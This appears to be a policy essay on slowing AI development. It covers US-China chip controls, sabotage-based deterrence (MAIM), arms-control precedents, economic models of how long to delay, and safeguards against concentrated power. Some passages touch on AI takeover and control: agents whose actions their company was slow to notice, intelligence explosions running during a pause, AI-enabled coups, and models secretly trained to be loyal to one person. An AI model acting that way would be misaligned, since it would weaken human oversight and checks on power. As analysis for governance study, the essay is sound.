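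Even fairly slow verification could support an agreement if the race were long, because the other parties could still respond to cheating by resuming the race. But if a few months of secret research could win the race for good, they would respond too late.

### A lead as a source of time

A country that is ahead can slow down for a while without falling behind. The estimates given earlier put Chinese models about eight months behind American ones, and Meta's open models about four months behind the best closed ones. People who want to extend America's lead argue that the country could use the extra time to work on safety. In IFP's best case, the lead would be more than two years, which is long enough for the one or two years of additional alignment research that Amodei wants.

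The time available could be shorter than the lead suggests. If Chinese companies automated their research and doubled their pace, they would make eight months' progress in four. They might also steal the newest model. Hendrycks and colleagues think American companies could protect their models from terrorists but not, realistically, from the most capable states. At most of these American companies, more than a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals, and removing them would drive talent abroad.

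A more basic problem is that the leading American companies are so close together that if Anthropic spent eight months on safety, OpenAI or Google would probably overtake it long before a Chinese company did. The United States can use its lead over China for safety work only if all its leading developers slow down together. Without a domestic limit, a longer lead mostly gives them more time to race each other.

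### Chip controls in December 2026

Export controls on chips are the main way the United States tries to preserve its lead. The Korea Times puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75% and China's at 15%. That five-to-one ratio is half of IFP's estimate. The controls have probably widened the gap, but heavy spending by American companies would have produced a large one anyway.

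Until November 2026, Chinese companies could get around US export controls by renting advanced chips in other countries. A rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that gives a company from China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At a typical 40% of their top speed, 750 H100s would need almost 13 months to perform 10^25 operations, the threshold in the House bill to ban superintelligence.

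The limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones, so a Chinese company might still be able to rent a smaller amount of computing power from each of several unconnected operators. That would be awkward for one big training run, but less so for thousands of separate experiments.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The public can comment until 19 January, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS will decide applications case by case, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes, so the rule's effect will depend heavily on how many BIS approves.

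The rule may not survive in its current form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously told companies that its regulations didn't cover providing computing power as a service. BIS had also supported a bill that would give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law.

The administration is also divided. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, although it belongs to the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling chips to China, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is more hawkish, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Trump said on 20 November that he wanted to sell China only "older chips". He said he would also accept selling none, but that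 China would then make its own.

China is already trying to develop its own advanced chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese buyers were meanwhile ordering few H200s, the most advanced chip they can get under an American licence, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind.

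### Does a longer lead harden the race?

Critics of export controls argue that trying to stay ahead makes the other side race harder. Asia Times (2026) reports a consensus among Chinese state media and commentators that more American restrictions will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. The low demand for H200s is consistent with this, although China would probably want its own chip industry anyway.

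The new rule also damaged relations. BIS released it days before Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen, and it took effect on the day they met. China's foreign ministry called it economic coercion, and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to CNN's *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示 それでも突きつけられる厳しい現実*. China dominates the supply of rare earths, metals that high-tech industries need. Despite a trade deal, its exports of them to the United States were still about 75% below the level before it imposed restrictions.

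Chip controls affect China's choice in the table in two opposite ways. They reduce what China can gain by racing, which should make it more willing to hold back. But if China thinks the United States will use its lead to win, it expects to gain nothing by holding back, so it has a strong reason to keep trying to catch up. An American government that wanted a deal would therefore need to show that it didn't intend to use its lead that way, and a domestic limit on automated research would be much better evidence of this than a speech.

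The United States could also offer to relax specified controls in return for inspections, and tighten them again if China broke the agreement. But every chip sold would help China race if it later abandoned the agreement, so the United States would have to relax the controls gradually. This approach would work only while China still wants American chips.

### Deterrence instead of agreement

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states might hold each other back without an agreement. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

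If a state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded. They would have a reason to act whether or not they thought the state could control its AI, because losing control would endanger everyone and keeping control could let the state dominate them.

Rivals could start with espionage and then secretly sabotage the project, for example by corrupting its training data. If that failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes and wider hostilities would come last, and Hendrycks and colleagues think strikes would probably be unnecessary. Hiding a data centre underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could also sabotage it during construction.

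No court can penalize a state for racing ahead, but a rival state could do so by sabotaging its AI project. If a disabled project is worth nothing, a state in the prisoner's dilemma does worse by racing alone than by holding back with its rival once the rival has more than a one-in-four chance of disabling the project. Hendrycks and colleagues think deterrence by sabotage is more realistic than a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want some of the capabilities that would trigger a moratorium, such as hacking, and a treaty without verification or the threat of force could not be enforced.

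Deterrence works only if states can detect a dangerous project in time. Hendrycks and colleagues are optimistic that they can, since a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone could be enough to spy on most AI companies. But stolen messages can be ambiguous, and a software-driven intelligence explosion could begin on chips that a company already uses for ordinary work. Even OpenAI was slow to notice what its own agents had done in July. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states need not rely on spying alone, because the threat of sabotage gives them leverage to demand inspections. They also suggest that AI inspectors could examine a facility and report only whether it was complying, without revealing its secrets. Such inspections would help a great deal, but they would require much of the cooperation that deterrence was supposed to replace.

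It is also unclear when a state should act. Hendrycks and colleagues are most worried about fully autonomous AI research, rather than research in which AI assists people. A company could stay within that standard while speeding up its research enormously, if it kept a few people nominally in charge. They say a state should expect sabotage if any rival considers its project an unacceptable risk, so the most nervous government would set the limit. They want states to tell each other their thresholds and likely responses in advance, but they list defining those thresholds among the problems that have no neat technical solution.

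The greatest danger is escalation. To limit it, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend improving cyberattacks so that states don't need to use missiles, building data centres far from cities, and agreeing not to fortify them. They note that training runs often fail on their own, which makes secret sabotage hard to identify. This may prevent a diplomatic crisis, but it also weakens deterrence, because a government that mistakes sabotage for a software bug doesn't learn that its rival is willing to act. A government might also mistake a real bug for sabotage and retaliate.

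*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that deterrence works only if the main governments already believe in it, and there may always be someone who doesn't. It also expects deterrence to be temporary, since better chips and algorithms will keep changing what a dangerous project looks like. But it accepts that the risk of escalation also rises in an unrestrained race.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that states may threaten sabotage by default if sabotage is easy enough. They could make such a standoff safer by showing each other more of what they are doing, or by reducing their AI infrastructure so that a sudden bid for dominance would take longer. Hendrycks and colleagues also don't want the standoff to last for decades, and they expect the risk of sabotage to encourage verification. Deterrence therefore seems more useful for pushing states toward an agreement than for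 permanently replacing one.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

In November 2024, the United States and China made a narrow agreement not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI, as The Korea Times notes. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on governing AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Shanghai's Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

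Trump and Xi met again in Washington in September. On 25 September the White House published a fact sheet announcing a communication channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the dialogue's next meeting due by November. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out that it wasn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

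On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to use the dialogue to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of AI. But he said nobody should have illusions about the two countries' differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* by 杨 and 王 (2026) for the state news agency Xinhua, Xi says in one sentence that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks and make sure that AI always remains under human control. That sentence follows longer remarks on Taiwan, trade and crime. The two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, not for AI specifically.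 The account doesn't mention military AI, joint guardrails or a slowdown.

American officials claimed more. Trump told NBC that he and Xi agreed it was good to have at least some minimum limits on AI, but when asked what "minimum" meant, he said they hadn't discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*). The next day, according to KJZZ, he announced that the two countries would create "joint guardrails" but didn't say what they would cover or when negotiations would begin.

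Bessent said the same day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from the talks included this, as VOA noted, and neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. When Trump told Fox News that he and Xi would work out sensible rules together, the Chinese embassy in Washington issued a statement repeating the wording about safety risks and human control, according to UDN's *川普稱與習近平對AI監管有共識 將合作制定安全規範*.

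The White House's written account includes the dialogue and the incident channel, and China's includes the aim of human control. The joint guardrails and the understanding on military AI rest on what American officials have said. Neither government has committed to slowing AI development, and Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of it. China's phrase "human control" could eventually justify limits on automated research, but Xi has not publicly proposed any to Trump.

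As of early December, the G20 summit is due to take place in Miami on 14–15 December, and Trump says Xi will attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The US–China trade truce expires on 10 January, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, so the leaders will have to divide their time between AI and tariffs.

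Britain takes over the G20 presidency in Miami, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants countries to agree on an AI safety "pact" at the next summit, in Manchester in November 2027. According to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, he will probably avoid any major move in Miami and begin with private talks. He would need American and Chinese approval, and even on his timetable the pact is almost a year away.

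### What arms control does and doesn't show

Arms control shows that rivals can limit dangerous technology without trusting each other. The United States and the Soviet Union were still rivals, though tensions had eased, when they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 1972. They signed it because each thought missile defences would encourage the other to build more missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues use the treaty as the model for an agreement not to fortify data centres. It lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

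The treaty limited large, fixed installations that satellites could see. Compliance was worse under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspection system. The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme for years after joining. An automated research facility seems more like a biological laboratory than a missile site, because the same building can be used for permitted or forbidden work.

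Negotiators can limit a ban to what they can detect. The 1963 test ban covered nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground explosions, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on inspections. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but both countries kept developing weapons through underground tests. An agreement that covered only large training runs might similarly push companies towards smaller experiments and better algorithms.

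Sometimes rivals cooperate because neither wants a third party to get something dangerous. In the 1990s the United States paid to help secure Soviet nuclear and chemical weapons through the Nunn–Lugar programme. Hendrycks and colleagues think the United States and China could both track AI chips for the same reason. Both governments worry about terrorists and criminals using AI, so tracking chips may be the easiest place to start. It would not slow either country's research, and it would give inspectors the experience and the register of chips that a later agreement would need.

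The Korea Times prefers the example of the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 set no binding limits on ozone-destroying chemicals, but it gave governments common definitions and a forum for sharing data. Researchers reported the ozone hole weeks later, and governments signed the binding Montreal Protocol in 1987. This is a good argument for using the new dialogue to agree on definitions and incident reports now. But industry could replace those chemicals with others, whereas a country that gave up automated research would have no substitute for the military or economic power that research might bring.

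AI may also leave negotiators much less time. The talks that produced the ABM Treaty began in November 1969 and took two and a half years, while the tenfold speed-up in the worked case takes about 17 months. If negotiators waited for an explosion to begin, they would probably still be negotiating definitions when it was well under way.

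## What delay costs, and who would have the power to impose it

Negotiations, waiting periods and halts all delay the benefits of advanced AI. If it would make people richer and cure diseases, each month of delay leaves some people poorer and lets others die. If it might also kill everyone, the delay could still be worthwhile. Economists and philosophers have built simple models that weigh the harm of delay against the risk of extinction.

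### Growth against the risk of extinction

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long people should use an AI that speeds up growth if each year of use carries some risk of extinction. In his model, they should continue until

v = g / δ

where g is the growth rate with AI, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates and the average person consumes about $40,000, so v is about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less need of extra goods.

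Suppose that AI raises growth to 10% a year and the risk of extinction is 1% a year, a figure Jones made up for illustration. People should then use the AI until v reaches 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, people should use the AI for 40 years. They would be 55 times richer if they survived, but the chance of extinction over that time would be one in three.

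If each doubling of consumption adds only half as much well-being as the one before, v equals 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today. It reaches 10, the value of g/δ when the risk is 1% a year, when c is 11/7, or about 1.57. People should therefore stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. If the risk were 2% a year, g/δ would be 5. Since v is already 6, they should not start, however slowly extra consumption loses its value.

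Explosive growth changes this less than one might expect. With growth of 30% and a yearly risk still at 1%, the same calculation gives about five years of use and a total risk of just under 5%. If tripling the growth rate also tripled the yearly risk, people should accept the same 4% risk for the same 57% gain, but over a year and a half. In this model, slowing down makes people safer only if it reduces the risk of each step of progress, rather than spreading the same risk over more years.

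Jones also considers a risk that people take only once, when they adopt the AI. He assumes that without the AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table shows the largest risk of extinction worth taking if each doubling of consumption adds half as much to well-being as the last. The middle column applies his formula to the usual threshold for explosive growth.

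| | 10% growth | 30% growth | Unlimited wealth at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifespans stay at 100 years | 4.9% | 6.3% | 7.1% |
| Lifespans double to 200 years | 29.0% | 29.9% | 30.4% |

The case for speed rests far more on medicine than on income. Even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, because well-being has a ceiling and Americans are already six-sevenths of the way to it. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because the gain and the possible loss are both measured in years of life.

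Jones compares adopting AI now with never adopting it, but most policies under discussion would only postpone it. Under his formula, with 10% growth and doubled lifespans, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts a 25% risk by just 0.2 percentage points, or a 5% risk by 0.6 points. Such small reductions are enough because people would still get the longer lives, only a year later. Jones points out that it may be best to wait while safety research can still reduce the risk.

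Jones's results also depend on how much weight future people are given. If they count almost as much as present people and AI does not lengthen lives, almost no risk of extinction is acceptable. If AI halves the death rate, a risk of over 90% can become acceptable, partly because births continue at the same rate and the population grows faster forever. Few people would accept that conclusion, which is a good reason not to base policy directly on the model. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, though many people think extinction is worse.

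### Counting only people alive today

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks what would be best for people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since ageing and disease will otherwise kill everyone. People now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it immediately would then increase their life expectancy if the risk of it killing everyone was below 97%. If it added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below 33%.

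That comparison also assumes that the alternative is never to launch. If safety research steadily reduces the risk, people can do better by waiting. In Bostrom's basic model, life expectancy is highest if they launch once the risk has fallen to

(m − n) / (m + s)

where m is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (2.5%), n is the rate afterwards (0.07%), and s measures how fast safety research reduces the risk. If the risk halves each year, s is 0.69 and people should launch at a risk of 3.4%. Starting from 25%, that takes 2.9 years. After that, another year of waiting would cost more lives through ordinary deaths than it would save from AI.

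If the risk falls by only 10% a year, they should launch when it reaches 19%, after 2.8 years. If it falls by less than about 7% a year, they should launch immediately, because waiting reduces the risk too little. Long delays are best only when the risk starts very high and falls at a moderate rate. For instance, if the risk starts at 95% and falls by 10% a year, they should wait more than 15 years.

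Caring less about the distant future makes the best wait longer, because the extra centuries of life count for less. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, a discount rate of 3% lengthens the best wait from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, it is best to launch immediately. People's interests also differ, because someone old or ill has less time to wait than a healthy 20-year-old.

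In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest just after a dangerous system exists, when researchers can test the system itself. The risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. The best pause often ends when one of these two faster periods does, after about four or sixteen months. He therefore favours developing AI quickly and pausing briefly before full deployment. In several of his scenarios, it would be best to speed up development now and pause later.

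A late pause comes after a system is built but before it is widely deployed, so a company could still use the system to automate its own research. An intelligence explosion could then take place during the pause. Bostrom's advice therefore needs a strict limit on internal deployment, which would have to be in place before the system is finished.

The model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It uses a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which gives the right average lifespan, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.75% of the world's population a year. If the risk starts at 25% and halves each year, using that rate instead raises the best wait from 2.9 years to 4.7.

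Better medicine would further reduce the harm of waiting. Bostrom gives the example of a breakthrough, expected within five years, that cuts age-related decline by 90% without superintelligence. Waiting 50 years would then harm people less than waiting ten years would at today's death rates. A halt that exempted medical AI would therefore be much easier to justify than one that stopped it.

### Counting future generations

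In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whose importance Bostrom's earlier work stressed. He adds that most people would never trade a large chance of dying soon for a chance of living to 1,000, and that Bostrom doesn't ask whether they consent. Haggstrom wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. No institution could easily arrange a worldwide vote, but his objection about consent also applies to leaving the decision to a few companies.

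A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* said that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. In the same discussion, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct moral view, though it might be part of it.

For someone who counts all future generations, ordinary deaths during a delay matter much less than extinction. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk of launching AI against the chance that something else destroys civilisation in the meantime. Under this model, humanity should wait as long as another year removes more risk from AI than other dangers add. The table compares this rule with Bostrom's, starting from a 25% risk. The last column assumes, for illustration, that other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction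 each year.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | People now alive, 2.5% death rate | People now alive, 0.75% death rate | All generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 101 years |
| 10% | 2.8 years | 13.5 years | 31 years |
| 50% | 2.9 years | 4.7 years | 7.4 years |
| 90% | 1.4 years | 1.9 years | 2.8 years |

(The 13.5 years is somewhat too long, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.)

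The moral views in the table's three columns lead to very different waits if safety research is slow, but if it is fast, they all lead to a wait of one to three years, close to the extra year or two that Amodei wants. So the most useful thing to learn is how much a year of safety research reduces the risk. Nobody has measured this, and both the 25% and the yearly falls in the table are guesses.

Governments and companies might not use the time well. Bostrom warns that a pause might start too early and people might lose patience before it becomes useful. Companies might spend it filling in forms, or the work might move to secret projects and less careful countries. A government could guard against some of this by extending the pause only when it produces results. For example, it might require companies to move chips and staff into safety work, then check whether their monitoring catches more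 sabotage than before the pause.

The models are also fragile. Houlden (2024) extended the model in Jones's *The AI Dilemma* by adding the option of pausing. He reported in August 2025 that an error in his code had hidden cases in which pausing was the best choice.

Binder was surprised at how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, even counting future generations. He also found that selfish actors should accept more risk than that. They might therefore respond to safer methods by launching sooner, which would cancel part of the benefit.

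### The jump after a pause

Another objection is that a pause could make later progress more abrupt. If companies stop training new frontier models but chips and algorithms keep improving, AI could leap ahead when the pause ends. Bostrom argues that this could be more dangerous than steady progress, because people would have had no intermediate models to learn from. In the extreme case, the pause would last until people could run dangerous models on ordinary home computers.

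The size of the jump depends heavily on the length of the pause. Suppose that each year companies' computing power triples and algorithms become six times as efficient, which is close to the current rate. After a two-year pause, companies could train a model with the equivalent of 324 times as much compute as when the pause began. After a 90-day pause, like the longer wait Amodei proposes between model generations, they could train one with the equivalent of only about twice as much.

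The size of the jump after a pause also depends on what the pause covers. If it also stopped progress in algorithms, two years of extra chips would produce a ninefold jump instead of a 324-fold one. The freeze in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would allow research on smaller models, so useful ideas could accumulate. Plan A and MIRI's draft would make the jump smaller because they restrict dangerous research directly.

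Companies might not accumulate chips as fast as the calculation assumes. A company that can't train better models has less reason to buy chips, though it would still want some to serve customers and could later use those for training.

Even a large jump only brings AI to where it would have been without the pause. The objection therefore holds only if the suddenness of the jump does more harm than the extra two years of preparation prevent. That is plausible if safety depends mainly on experience with each new generation of AI, but less plausible if it depends on slow work such as training inspectors and securing data centres.

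An intelligence explosion makes the objection stronger. If a two-year pause delayed full automation of AI research, the loop would start with nine times as many chips to run AI researchers and their experiments. Research would go nine times as fast from the first day, by the formula from Greenblatt used earlier. A government that expected this would need to cap the number of chips during the pause, or keep limiting how many of them companies could use for automated research afterward.

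Lifting the pause in stages would also help. Raising the limit about sevenfold three times would cover the 324-fold gap, with safety tests after each increase. This would be politically difficult because companies with idle chips and close competitors would press hard to remove the whole limit at once.

### How growth could concentrate power

Delay also affects who ends up in control. Chan and colleagues point out that companies, states and branches of government can check each other only while none of them can vastly out-think and out-execute the rest. An intelligence explosion could end that balance. A state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and its rivals might attack first to prevent this. A company with secret access to much better AI could use it to persuade the officials meant to regulate the company.

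A small lead in time can become a large lead in capability. Edwards and Emberson estimated in 2026 that open models are about four months behind the best closed ones, a figure that Chan and colleagues cite. If two developers went through the same tenfold speed-up four months apart, the leader could be more than three years ahead for a while, measured at today's pace of progress. The leader could also have a huge AI workforce. If OpenAI's computing capacity really could do the work of 20 million researchers, that workforce would be about ten times the size of the US federal government's civilian staff.

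The danger inside a country is that leaders would need fewer people to obey them. In August 1991, a coup by Soviet hardliners collapsed partly because an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building. AI systems that ran weapons, police records and tax offices might not refuse. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, is about how a small group could seize power in this way. Chan and colleagues cite it when they warn that automating key state functions would reduce the human support a takeover needs.

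They also give reasons for hope. If good AI spreads quickly, perhaps nobody will get far enough ahead to dominate, and better defences could make the world more stable. Slowing the leaders would give followers time to catch up, so even people who doubt that AI will escape human control have a reason to support pacing.

### How controls could concentrate power

A government that can slow AI research also has a dangerous power. The companies could be accused of acting as a cartel, and a government could similarly abuse its power by slowing every company except its favourite, as Chan and colleagues warn. If it halved the pace of every developer but one for a year, the exempt company would gain six months on the others. That is a large lead, because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

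The government might also exempt itself from a pause. Bostrom warns that a pause with an exception for national security could move AI from companies into the military, where there would be less openness and perhaps less skilled safety work. Such a pause could also make a coup easier. The public might believe that it had limited everyone when it had given one institution a monopoly.

How much power a pause creates depends on who imposes it. Bostrom prefers that a leading company slow down voluntarily, using up its lead. This needs no new agency and ends on its own when a competitor catches up, but with leads of only a few months it can't last long. A government moratorium can last longer, but it can also continue after it is no longer needed. A worldwide ban is the hardest to escape and so the hardest to reverse, because no country would be left to show that development could go well. Enforcing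 it might also require oppressive surveillance. Bostrom sees more promise in a limited deal in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

### Safeguards on both kinds of power

The same safeguards can restrain a dominant developer and an overbearing regulator, but they don't work equally well against both.

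| Safeguard | Against a runaway lead | Against abuse of controls | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared access | Gives legislators, courts and rivals comparable AI | Helps outsiders challenge an order | Can spread dangerous capabilities |
| Several keyholders | No single leader can put powerful AI into the army or police | No single official can slow a company | Fails if one person controls them all |
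| Courts | Can stop illegal uses that come to light | Can overturn an order that favours one company | Slow, and useless if leaders ignore them |
| Published rules | Show whose orders government AI should follow | Make favouritism easier to spot | Somebody must check that practice matches |
| Expiry dates | Little help, because a lead doesn't expire | End the power unless legislators renew it | Renewal can become routine |

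Shared access is the most important protection against a runaway lead. Chan and colleagues suggest buying AI tools that strengthen the checks between branches of government. A legislature could then use AI to review an agency's records as fast as the agency produces them. But a model that can find flaws in government systems is also useful to hackers. Giving a few public bodies supervised access is much safer than releasing the model to everyone, though it protects against abuse only if those bodies are independent.

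Requiring several officials to approve a delay works best with a majority rule. Suppose three officials must decide whether to slow a company, and each has a 10% chance of making the wrong decision. If all three must agree, they would almost never approve an abusive order, but they would block a justified one 27% of the time. If two are enough, they would approve 2.8% of abusive orders and block 2.8% of justified ones. These figures assume that the officials decide independently. A president who could dismiss all three would control the decision, so Congress and the courts should choose some of them.

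Courts can act quickly by their own standards. President Truman seized most of America's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later. If AI were advancing ten times as fast as it is today, it would make what is now a year and a half of progress in that time. If a government order had slowed every AI company but one, the ruling could come too late to undo the exempt company's lead. A law could require a judge to review such an order within days, and let the judge extend it to the exempt company while the case continued.

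Chan and colleagues propose that governments tell the public how their AI systems should behave, which would cost little and could start immediately. An order to slow research could also be made public, and it should name the test a company failed and apply the same test to its competitors. Publication doesn't prove that the AI in use is the one the rules describe, so auditors would have to check that and look for hidden training that made it loyal to one person.

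Expiry dates are most useful for emergency powers, since officials have to justify them again once the emergency has passed. They are less suitable for the rules on government AI. A ban on using AI to break the law, for example, should not lapse just because legislators failed to renew it.

All of these safeguards would be hardest to apply to a secret military programme, because the public couldn't use its models and judges might never hear of a complaint. A law that slowed civilian research should cover military research too, or at least give security-cleared inspectors and a few legislators from both parties the right to see it. Otherwise a government could comply with every published rule while building its own lead.
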